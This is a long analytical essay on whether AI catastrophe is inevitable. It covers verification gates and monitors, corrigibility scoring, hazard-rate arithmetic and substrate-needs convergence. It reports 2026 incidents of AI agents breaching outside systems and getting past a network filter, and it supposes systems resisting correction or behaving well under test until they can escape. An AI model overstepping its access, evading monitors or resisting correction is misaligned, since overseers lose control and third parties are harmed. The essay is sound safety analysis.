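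The other two are stated like theorems but have not been proved. Yao proves a result about TAUTOLOGY, but his three options do not follow from it, and the conjecture about generality, agency and alignment has no proof. That conjecture may still turn out to be the most accurate of the four about the systems that developers will build in the next few years. The evidence will come from attempts to build aligned general agents, and one clear success would refute it.

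## Systems that can be checked, and which errors to prefer

A verifier that cannot be both sound and complete can still be sound. Designers who insist on soundness run only the systems their verifier passes. It will refuse some safe systems, and they accept that loss of usefulness to avoid catastrophe. This is the main technical objection to the five-line argument. Premise 1 is false if any system that passes counts as autonomous general AI. Even if none does, people who forgo autonomous general AI can still use every system that passed, so they lose less than the argument suggests.

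### The price of each error

Suppose a company's AI assistant proposes 1,000 programs, of which 50 would do harm, and a gate decides which of them may run. A strict gate passes only programs that it can prove harmless. A lenient gate refuses only programs that look suspicious. The results might be:

| Gate | Safe programs passed | Safe programs refused | Harmful programs passed | Harmful programs refused |
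|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 380 | 570 | 0 | 50 |
| Lenient | 931 | 19 | 5 | 45 |

The strict gate makes 570 mistakes and the lenient gate only 24, but the mistakes have different costs. Suppose each safe program that runs earns the company $1,000. The strict gate then earns $380,000, and the lenient gate earns $931,000 minus the damage from five harmful programs. If each harmful program does $10,000 of damage, perhaps by sending customers the wrong orders, the lenient gate still earns $881,000. If each does $1 million of damage, the lenient gate loses the company about $4.1 million. The two gates earn the same when each harmful program does $110,200 of damage, because the total damage then equals the $551,000 earned by the 551 extra safe programs that the lenient gate passes.

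Forgoing the assistant would bring no benefit. The strict gate is therefore the better choice, however much harm a bad program could do, provided that the gate is sound and takes few resources to run.

False refusals can be serious too. If a hospital's gate refuses a safe program that matches donated kidneys to patients, people may die. But the hospital can re-examine the program next week, whereas nobody can withdraw an approval after a catastrophe.

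The lenient gate's record also depends on who writes the programs. It stopped 45 of the 50 harmful ones, but an assistant that wanted to do harm and could predict the gate might get all 50 through. The strict gate relies on proofs, which hold no matter who wrote the program.

### What a gate can promise

Pérez-Acle's admission theorem describes what a gate can achieve without recognising every safe program. Suppose a bank requires its gate to pass the payroll program and the monthly reports, and to refuse any program that would ever open the safe. The bank does not mind what happens to other harmless programs. According to the theorem, a gate that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when there is a list of programs that contains everything the gate must pass and nothing it must refuse, and an algorithm can determine whether any given program is on that list. If the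 gate may leave some programs waiting for ever, the algorithm only has to confirm membership for programs that are on the list.

The proof is that the programs a successful gate passes form such a list, and anyone with such a list can use it as a gate.

What the gate can do therefore depends on which programs it has to pass. No list will work if the bank wants it to pass every safe program. Nor will any list work if the gate has to pass every safe version of HaltHarm, the program that runs another program and then does something harmful, even if it may refuse everything else. But if the bank needs only programs with no instruction for opening the safe, the list is easy to check.

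Engineers already use gates of this kind. The eBPF verifier lets a program extend the core of an operating system only if the verifier can prove that the program is safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the gate only has to check the proof. Both methods reject some safe programs.

Another option is a monitor, which lets every program run but blocks the forbidden action when a program attempts it. A monitor on the safe stops every attempt to open it and never interferes with programs that don't try. It limits what programs can do instead of predicting what they will do, so it avoids the choice between false approvals and false refusals. This works only if the monitor can recognise the forbidden action in time and no program can bypass it.

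### How often the hard cases arise

Pérez-Acle also ran simulations to find out how often ordinary programs are unsafe. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and only 1.6% were unsafe. He then tested a simple lenient gate, which runs a program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if it has not opened the safe by then.

With a limit of eight steps, the gate missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. With 32 steps, it missed at most 0.2% at any length. With 64 steps, it missed two programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none. Most unsafe programs opened the safe within the first few steps.

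One rule required a program to publish the same report whichever secret memo it received. The gate rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that complied with this rule, however long it ran them. Each of these programs publishes the same endless report for both memos but at different speeds, so the two copies never match when the test stops.

Programs written to defeat a gate gave very different results. For each of eight gates, Pérez-Acle wrote a program that asks the gate for a verdict on the program and then does the opposite. He repeated the test with eight time limits. The gate that ran the program for the whole time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

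The seven gates erred in different directions. One rejected any program whose text contained the forbidden instruction, so it rejected the program written to defeat it, which then did nothing. Another approved every program, and its error let the safe open. An adversary can make a sound gate reject a harmless program but not approve a harmful one.

The simulations have two main limitations. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that random programs may not resemble anything an AI system would write. He also left out programs whose true status he could not establish, and those may well have included the hardest ones.

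He also measured how many safe machines a strict test excludes, by examining every possible machine of a very simple kind. A list of machines with no instruction for opening the safe never included an unsafe one, but it included only 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. The coverage of an equally crude list for the rule about memos fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Less crude methods can do much better, at least on small programs. Across all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, his sound methods reached a verdict on safety for 98.2% of them and were never wrong.

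### Building only from proven parts

Designers can also avoid the hard cases by building systems that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose starting with a finite set of components proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways proven to preserve alignment. The second requirement is essential because a program that reads passwords and a program that sends emails may each be harmless, but together they can leak the passwords. Designers could build infinitely many systems this way, and every one would be aligned by construction.

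In this proposal, a system is "aligned" if a judge returns "true" for every output. The judge is a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" or "false". Melo and colleagues also require the system to halt on every input, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A feedforward network meets this requirement, since it performs a fixed amount of computation. In principle, people could run it on every possible input and check every output with the judge. But there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible black-and-white images of just 20 by 20 pixels, which is too many to check.

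Their more practical suggestion is a filter. The system releases an output only if the judge approves it. Otherwise it returns a standard reply that the judge is known to accept, such as "I can't help with that". The judge therefore approves everything that leaves the system, whatever the network inside has learned. The drawback is that users sometimes get the standard reply when they wanted something useful.

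Guaranteeing that an agent halts is harder, because an agent runs a model repeatedly in a loop, and the loop may go on forever even if every run halts. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with time. The penalty is a weaker safeguard, since it encourages the agent to stop but does not force it to.

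Loops cause another problem because the judge assesses only one output at a time. An agent might ask a bank clerk for an account number in one message and a security code in the next. A judge that saw the messages separately might approve both.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned but does not make the system aligned. They also say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

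#### When the system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a system loses its certificate when it modifies itself. People can certify each new version, but this may take a very long time, and a version that starts work before the verdict is uncertified until then. He adds that this doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

The reply succeeds against a system that can rewrite every part of itself, including its filter, but it is much weaker if the filter runs on a separate computer that the system cannot alter. The filter requires only that the model halt, which a time limit ensures. Even if the model retrained itself every night, the filter would still check each output before releasing it. The system would lose only the ability to rewrite its own filter, which few users would miss.

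Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses Löb's theorem to argue that no containment can be foolproof. Suppose an AI system acts only when it can prove that an action is good, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true, so the first system cannot prove that its successor's proofs will be reliable. But the theorem limits what a system can prove about its own rules of reasoning. People outside the system can use stronger rules, or they can filter the successor's outputs without relying on its reasoning.

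### Guarantees for a narrow set of goals

The judge would be easier to define if it had to enforce only a few goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives a reason to keep the number small. In his model, *N* human and artificial agents have *M* objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness. How well each objective is met depends on which of *D* possible states the world is in. The agents exchange messages until their estimates for every objective are very likely to be within a small ε of each other. Nayebi generously assumes that the agents are rational, cooperative and have unlimited computing power, although they may start with different beliefs.

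Even so, a later version of the paper proves that in the worst case the number of bits the agents exchange must grow at least in proportion to *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε). Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable, but the formula alone does not establish this. For 100 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 1/1,000, it gives around 100,000 bits, ignoring a constant factor, which is less data than a small photograph.

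Aligning a system takes an impractical amount of work if people need a separate objective for nearly every state of the world. Under some further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the work also grows in proportion to the number of states, *D*, and 300 yes-or-no facts are enough to produce 2³⁰⁰ states. For agents with limited computing power, the work can grow exponentially with *D*. These bounds are good evidence that nobody can align a system in every rare situation. Nayebi recommends choosing a few objectives and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

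#### Corrigibility

Corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction, is his candidate for such a small set. Soares and colleagues described it in 2015. A corrigible system shuts down when asked, neither blocks its off switch nor tries to get itself switched off, and builds only successors that behave in the same way. Otherwise it gets on with its task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can secure all of this in every environment, if the system can tamper with its reward and some catastrophic states earn it points. He therefore gives the system five separate scores, in order of priority:

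1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

Each score has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower priority cannot outweigh a higher one. For example, the weights might be 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, with task scores between −1 and 1. The first score is 1 if the system waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it, so after weighting, waiting earns 16 points more than acting on this score. Acting gains nothing for the off switch, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. It could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task. These gains total 13 points, so the system does best by waiting.

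Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, a system that maximises the total in a single round meets all the criteria except the one about successors, which do not arise in one round. The system also benefits people on average if the person in charge switches it off whenever stopping is better than continuing, and if switching it off is not harmful on average.

This is a real guarantee, but it covers an assistant that asks a person before every action, and premise 1 is not about such assistants.

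Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, to successors that inherit the five scores, and to scores that the system has learned imperfectly. The bound on the probability of failure is then proportional to the size of the errors. But the theorem requires the loss from one violation now to exceed everything the system could gain later, which is possible only for an extremely short-sighted system.

To see why, let *w* be the fourth weight, and suppose a point in the next round is worth γ points now. A violation of the fourth priority lowers the total by less than *w*. The four largest weights are all at least *w*, so Nayebi's formula allows the total for one round to vary by more than 8*w*. All later rounds together can be worth more than 8*w* × γ/(1 − γ). To keep this below *w*, the system must value a point in the next round at less than a ninth of a point now.

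Even then, the bound on failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the errors by more than 400 million. A better proof might relax these conditions, but the current one supports few conclusions about an agent that works for hours towards a distant goal.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent, perhaps one that a hacker has altered, will ever stop being corrigible. He claims that a fast randomised test can settle the question for a limited number of steps. This is too strong as stated, because Yao's policies, which come from logical formulas, can misbehave on a single input out of 2¹⁰⁰, and random runs would almost certainly miss it. A fast test that always caught such inputs would also solve TAUTOLOGY. Short tests can show that a violation is unlikely, but cannot rule it out.

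### What a proof leaves out

Defenders of the five-line argument can accept all these guarantees and reply that a proof covers only a model of the world. Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event, "not a model of harm". A program that provably never opens the safe might still email the combination to a thief. The bank could forbid that too, but the program might print the combination or hide it in the staff rota, so the bank could lose its money even if the gate enforced every rule.

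The bank would like to forbid harm itself, but a gate can only enforce a written definition of harm. Haider doubts that anyone can write one, because moral rules are hard to codify. Suppose a driverless car must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and injure its passengers. Under one moral theory it should save the larger number, while under another it must not deliberately harm the passengers, who trusted it with their lives. Haider infers that no set of moral guidelines written in advance can fully contain an AI system.

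The main obstacle to preventing catastrophe is that a gate has to evaluate an action before its consequences occur. Disagreement about hard cases matters less here, because almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be harmful. To decide whether an email or a purchase could contribute to a catastrophe, the gate needs a model that connects small actions to distant effects. If that model is wrong, the gate can approve a dangerous action even when the proof is flawless.

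A cautious designer could forbid every action whose effects nobody can model. That would restore soundness, but it might also rule out most useful actions. Almost any message to a person could in principle persuade them to do something dangerous, so the gate might have to block all messages. A research agent that cannot write to colleagues, order supplies or run new code is not much use for finding a cheaper battery material. In the example of the 1,000 programs, such a gate might pass four safe programs instead of 380 and earn $4,000, which is barely better than forgoing the assistant.

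This is the best reply to the technical objection, but it depends on how much useful work can pass a sound gate, which no impossibility theorem settles. That amount probably varies a great deal between tasks. A gate can completely check the result of a program that sorts numbers, but there is no comparable test for a system that advises a government.

Haider thinks complete containment is unattainable but does not conclude that society must forgo advanced AI. Haider advises abandoning the pursuit of perfect control and putting the computing power, time and money into managing risk instead. That means validating systems before their behaviour does damage, monitoring them as they run, and having people review their decisions and intervene. Haider would also keep using formal verification for the partial assurance it can give.

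This is good advice for harms that people can notice and repair, but Haider's case for it sets the standard for control too high. Haider defines complete control as being able to predict everything an AI system will do and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every situation. A sound gate does not need to predict everything. For example, the monitor on the safe works without any other information about the programs it watches.

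Strict gates are easier to justify when harm is irreversible, because detection may come too late. They are most practical for actions that are easy to specify and that most useful work does not require, such as sending an order to a machine that makes DNA or copying the system's own parameters to an outside computer. A lenient gate with good monitoring may be enough for actions that people can undo.

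## Whether a system without a guarantee must end in catastrophe

Suppose developers run an autonomous general AI that no sound gate has passed. According to premise 2, it will sooner or later escape containment, and according to premise 3, its escape will be catastrophic. Whether these predictions are correct depends on how likely an escape is in any year, whether that likelihood rises or falls, and what people can still do afterwards.

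### How small risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given period, provided that none has happened before. If it is *p* a year and never changes, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Hazard rate | Risk within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
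|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% a year, halving each decade | 9.6% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is constant and above zero, the total risk climbs towards certainty, so the arithmetic behind "sooner or later" is correct. But the wait can be very long. A catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 69 years at 1% a year, but only after about 6,900 years at 0.01%.

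If the rate halves each decade, the total risk never approaches certainty. The first decade contributes at most 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on. These upper limits never add up to more than 20%, and the actual total is about 18.2%. Humanity would have a better than four in five chance of never suffering a catastrophe, even though every year carries some risk.

The rate has to fall fast enough, though. Suppose it is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second, 1 in 103 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 100/(100 + *n*), which is one half after a century, one tenth after 900 years, and approaches zero over time. The total risk stays below 100% only if the yearly rates add up to a finite number and no single year's rate is 100%.

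Some industries have reduced their risk fast enough for decades at a time. *Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) found that an airline passenger's risk of being killed has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. But airlines learned a great deal from crashes, and nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

Lacking a guarantee is also different from knowing that the hazard rate is above zero. Suppose people think a system is equally likely to be permanently safe or to have a hazard rate of 1% a year. They have no guarantee, so premise 1 is true. Yet the total risk of catastrophe approaches only 50% over time, because the system has an even chance of never failing. If a century passes without a catastrophe, they can raise their estimate that the system is safe from 50% to 73%.

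Premises 2 and 3 also need separate estimates. Suppose AI systems escape ten times a year, and each escape has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe. An escape in the first year is almost certain, but the chance of a catastrophe over a century is only 0.1%. Yao arrived at alarming error rates by missing this distinction. But the risk grows with the number of systems. If a hundred companies each run a system with a hazard rate of 0.01% a year, and the systems fail independently, the risk over a century is 63%, compared with 1% for a single system.

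### Permanent control and perpetual motion

Yampolskiy has compared permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including one in which he made this comparison. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A perpetual motion machine is impossible, and controlling a superintelligence for ever would require a perpetual safety machine.
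2. Such control would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.
3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. (Yampolskiy left this premise unstated, and the language models supplied it.)
4. The system keeps changing itself and meets hostile people. It can also store parts of its code elsewhere, so verification never reaches certainty.
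5. An existential failure leaves no second chance.
6. So nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

The conclusion is a version of premise 1. Even if every step is right, premise 2 still needs an argument that the yearly risks add up to certain catastrophe.

The comparison with perpetual motion is the weakest step in the argument. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, but nobody has found a similar law for safety. People can also keep adding effort from outside, whereas a perpetual motion machine must run without outside energy. Lighthouse keepers kept lamps burning for centuries by refilling them, even though no lamp could burn forever on one tank of oil.

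The forum post *Designing for perpetual control* develops the comparison more carefully. A motion machine runs down as it loses energy to its surroundings. A learning machine keeps running, but its contact with the world gradually changes it, and it may stop working as its makers intended. If only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe, the post asks, won't the machine eventually make an unsafe one?

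A system without a guarantee would end in catastrophe if it chose its changes at random. But most drivers stay on the road because they steer, even though there are far more ways to drive off it. The author answers with Landry and Ellen's argument that no steering could cope with the "complex evolutionary dynamics" involved. The comparison with perpetual motion adds nothing to that argument.

A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* objected that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same reasoning would apply to people. The reply was that the danger depends on whether the machine can do without conditions that the thing at risk needs. A machine that does not breathe could poison all the air and survive, whereas people could not. This is a good reason to worry more about machines than about people, but it also implies that endless learning alone is not enough to cause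 a catastrophe.

The claim about bugs is true of large programs, but safety requires only that no bug lead to a catastrophe. Airliners fly safely with faulty software because most faults are minor and the crew or a backup system can deal with many of the others. If a small gate on a separate computer checks every action, then mainly the gate has to be free of serious bugs, and it may be simple enough to verify.

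Yampolskiy's point about code stored elsewhere is stronger. An AI agent might leave instructions on a public web page, read them a month later and follow them. An engineer who verified only the agent's original code would miss them. But a proof that holds for every possible input also covers whatever the agent reads on that page.

Yampolskiy thinks "safer" is not enough because of the last step, that there is no second chance. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he accepts that people may get several attempts at controlling simpler systems, but cites the view that they will get only one at the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence. If so, the hazard rate for simpler systems could fall as people learn from their mistakes, but it is uncertain whether those lessons would carry over to a superintelligence. A system capable enough to recognise a test might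 behave well until it could escape for good, leaving its developers no small failures to learn from.

Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures at each stage. For example, a personal AI assistant might block manipulative messages from other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He may be too optimistic about the speed of those countermeasures, but no theorem rules them out.

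### Could more training make the danger grow?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to rise. It argues that a system's goals always differ a little from its developers' goals. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, and training never produces exactly what they ask for, because the model has a limited size, the training data are only a sample, and training stops before it finds the best solution.

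A small difference between a measure and what people want may be harmless until someone tries hard to maximize the measure. Suppose a helpline pays its staff for each call they finish. Staff who finish eight calls an hour instead of four may be working more efficiently, but if they finish 60, they are probably hanging up on people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure often stops tracking what people want once it becomes a target. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. They expect a general-purpose agent past that point to resist correction, because correction would lower its score, and to end up permanently outside human control.

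Their case that some difference always remains is convincing, but the step from a small difference to a disaster is less secure. The mathematical results they rely on allow both mild and severe outcomes. The writers call the severe ones plausibly the default because the mild ones require special conditions. Like Johnston's sketch, their argument assumes instrumental convergence, which some researchers dispute is inevitable.

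Maier and colleagues want a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI, which they think would contain the risk. They do not conclude that society must give the technology up. If they are right, the hazard rate rises under unlimited optimisation, but people can stop the rise. The limit would be hard to set, because nobody knows where the breaking point is.

### Selection for conditions that kill people

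Landry and Ellen have the most ambitious argument for premises 2 and 3. It concerns only self-sufficient learning machinery, which is how Ellen defines general AI. *The Control Problem* sets out their reasoning informally:

1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to make replacements.
2. The parts vary, because the machinery learns new code and changes its hardware.
3. Some variants happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or produce more copies. Those variants become more common.
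4. Hardware and human bodies need different conditions. For example, making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C, and chips run best when very cold.
5. The machinery can detect and correct only a small fraction of its effects on the world.
6. The environment therefore drifts towards what the machinery needs, until people can no longer live in it.

Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material something is made of. It doesn't require any machine to want more resources or plan anything. Suppose one type of automated factory happens to leak a gas that slows the corrosion of its circuits. Its machines break down less often, so it builds more factories of the same type, and the gas accumulates in the air. If the gas is poisonous, people die even though no machine intended to harm them.

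Safeguards could make the problem worse. If a safety system removes every harmful variant it detects, the only harmful variants left are those it cannot detect, much as antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria to multiply. Ellen also compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. The parasite is far simpler than a rat, but it can change the rat's behaviour in a way that helps it reach its next host.

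He admits that the comparison is flawed, since a parasite harms its host, whereas the variants he has in mind might help the machinery. He argues that the human safeguards would then be a burden on the machinery, like an immune system that attacks useful bacteria, and that selection would tend to remove those safeguards.

Landry estimates that the whole process would take less than 500 years. Ellen explains why it might be much faster than biological evolution. The machinery would begin with working technology, copy code almost perfectly and make new hardware in days or months. It would also change the environment quickly because the Earth is so far from ideal for it. Ellen does not calculate the 500-year figure from these reasons, however. For comparison, a constant hazard rate of about 0.9% a year would make extinction 99% likely over that period.

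*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* makes the related argument that a barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, because one brief pinhole could let through a machine "species" that then multiplied until it had consumed all carbon-based life.

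The argument about barriers assumes that nobody could stop the machines once they got through. Some invaders are hard to remove, but people eradicated smallpox after it had spread around the world. A machine species might well be harder to eradicate, especially if it were intelligent, but that doesn't follow from the existence of a pinhole in the barrier and has to be shown separately.

#### Porter's objections

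Mitchell Porter, the commenter who had raised the possibility of toy worlds, gave Ellen the most detailed criticism. He thought the pressure from machines' physical needs was real and deserved study, but he saw no reason it had to outweigh every opposing pressure. He suggested that machines could use the rest of the solar system and leave the Earth alone.

Ellen replied that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to leave, because a population of machines has no single decision-maker. Even if most left, some would stay because the Earth already had what they needed, and a few decades of their presence could end human civilisation. This reply is good if the machines are independent of one another, but weaker if they share a goal and can police those that stay.

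Porter then gave two examples of restraint. Parents can toilet-train a toddler, so perhaps developers could give a machine a similar aversion to pollution. Many Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for generations, although the meat would feed them. Ellen answered that evolution has prepared children to learn from the adults they depend on, and that one child's lapse does little damage. He thought the cow example was too recent to show much about evolution, and noted that people and cows need similar conditions. Among machines, he argued, restraint would have to be almost universal, because a small group of exceptions could keep growing.

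These replies show that the examples do not prove machines would be safe. But Ellen claims that convergence on extinction is inevitable, which requires showing that restraint could not last, so Porter needed only to show that it might.

Porter also suggested using so many backup safeguards that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once. Ellen accepted that this works for aircraft, whose software does not constantly rewrite itself, but thought that machines that learn would change in ways their original safeguards could not handle. Safeguards can be updated too, and whether they could keep up is an empirical question.

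Ellen thinks they could not, mainly because any control system can measure and influence only a few of the machinery's effects, whereas selection can act on all of them. He calls this a "fundamental inequality". He says a critic would have to show that the selection is simple enough to model inside the machinery.

This asks too much of the critic. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring and correcting the temperature, without tracking the air molecules. Similarly, machinery meant to protect people could measure the air, water and temperature they need and correct dangerous changes without tracing every cause. Ellen objects that temperature is a misleading example because countless other conditions matter. Some might be hard to notice until it was too late. That makes protection difficult, but the number of uncontrolled effects does not show that any of them must be lethal.

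### Could an aligned system prevent the drift?

A different objection, from a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that one AI system could be aligned with people and powerful enough to control all the others. It would notice that selection was making the Earth uninhabitable and would prevent this, if necessary by shutting down every AI system, including itself. It could also protect its goals with error-correcting codes, which repair copying mistakes.

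Error correction is very effective when errors are clearly defined. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit and restores it by majority vote. If each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing between checks, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million. If the copies fail independently, adding more of them over time could make the risk at each check fall fast enough for the total risk to stay below 1 for ever.

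Ellen replied that the critic was giving error correction a "magical quality". An error-correcting code can restore a changed bit, but it cannot determine whether a newly learned idea is safe. At that level, it is unclear what counts as an error. Monitoring software also has side effects, so something else must monitor it. While the system inspects a new component, the component's effects may already be spreading. The system cannot stop all its software during the inspection, because the inspector is part of that software.

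Ellen is right that perfect copying would not make new ideas safe. But the critic's system needs only to protect its basic goals and judge new ideas by them. It could test a new component on a small scale before installing it everywhere, though the test might not reveal every effect. Ellen's arguments show that the system could make mistakes, but not that it would fail to correct the fatal ones. The critic's case is also incomplete, since nobody knows how to build an aligned system of this kind.

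*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises Landry and Ellen's argument without taking a side. In the discussion below it, supporters and critics agreed that the argument depends on the premise that a superintelligence would need more control than any system could have. The post leaves this premise unproven. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, a supporter answered that understanding the argument took a long time and pointed to more informal explanations. The premise may be true, but readers have little reason to treat it as a theorem.

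Another commenter argued that small errors need not build up, since people run many complicated systems with very few failures. A capable AI system could also work well below its limits and use the spare capacity for safety. One reply to *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* cited a Boeing airliner that lost part of its fuselage in flight in 2024, although the company and its regulator had procedures to prevent such faults. The example shows that good procedures sometimes fail. But Landry and Ellen's argument requires failures to become increasingly likely, and in aviation they have become less likely over the past half-century.

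A third commenter argued that an aligned AI that could foresee its own corruption would act to prevent the harm, just as a villager bitten by a werewolf would make sure that he couldn't kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. The reply was that the AI might not stay aligned long enough, or might have other goals that it valued more. Both are possible, but the post was about a system that starts out aligned. The argument works only if the drift is predictable enough for Landry and Ellen to be sure of it today, yet the system fails to act on the same prediction while it still cares about people.

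### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sociologists have long debated whether complex technology must eventually fail. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Misled about how much water the reactor contained, they cut back the emergency supply that was refilling it.

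Perrow argued that two properties together make such accidents unavoidable. One is complex interaction, in which small faults combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. The other is tight coupling, in which each event leads so quickly to the next that there is little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a timetabling mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers know what to watch. A nuclear power station has both properties. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can fail or mislead people.

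Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also did not think that every such accident would be a catastrophe. Three Mile Island released little radiation and killed nobody directly. His theory therefore supports a version of premise 2 but not premise 3.

Perrow also didn't recommend giving up every technology that was bound to have accidents. He compared the damage each could do with its benefits and the cost of alternatives, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict genetic research and some shipping, and tolerate aircraft, chemical plants and mines while improving them. Some of these judgements now look doubtful, particularly about nuclear power, since burning coal has killed far more people, but he was right that inevitable accidents don't settle whether a technology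 is worth having.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, jets land in quick succession on a short, crowded deck, and many of the crew are barely out of school. The crew train constantly and check one another's work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

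In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. This set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sent pilots running to jets armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

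Sagan found many near misses of this kind and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. But the United States has never had an accidental nuclear war. That record could reflect good safeguards, good luck or both, and a few decades is too short a period to distinguish a very low hazard rate from a moderately low one.

Autonomous general AI would probably have both of Perrow's properties. Its developers could not foresee all its behaviour, and copies of it could act much faster than people could respond. The methods of high-reliability organisations might lower the risk, but they suit technologies that stay much the same while staff learn to handle them. A system that keeps learning may change before its operators understand it.

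Both theories also deal mainly with accidents, whereas an AI system might deliberately look for a way past its safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail by accident once in 1,000 attempts, all three will fail together only once in a billion attempts on average. But an AI system that can find a way past one of them may be able to get past all three.

### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least six incidents between July and September 2026 in which their AI agents reached outside systems without permission. The largest was an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably caused it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents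 had taken part. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three other organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The companies investigated, published their findings and paused some of their training and testing.

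These incidents show that containment fails in practice, even at companies with strong reasons to maintain it, and that an escape does not always cause a catastrophe. Premise 3 is therefore false if it covers every escape, although it could still be true of escapes by more capable systems.

Six survivable escapes are weak evidence about the next one. Even if the six were independent and equally dangerous, they would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of catastrophe as high as 39% per escape. The real chance for these agents was presumably far lower, since they lacked many of the abilities a catastrophe would require. A more capable system might copy itself widely, hide from investigators or resist shutdown. People's chance of surviving its escape would depend on those abilities and on the defences in place at the time.

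## What forgoing such systems would mean

Forgoing much more capable systems can look like the safe choice because people might not survive the escape of one, and Premise 4 makes forgoing them the only alternative to accepting that risk. People could forgo nearly all advanced AI or only a narrow class of it, for six months or for ever. A company that decides to stop cannot make its rivals stop too. What people would lose by forgoing such systems, and their chance of success, depend on which systems they forgo, for how long, and how many developers take part.

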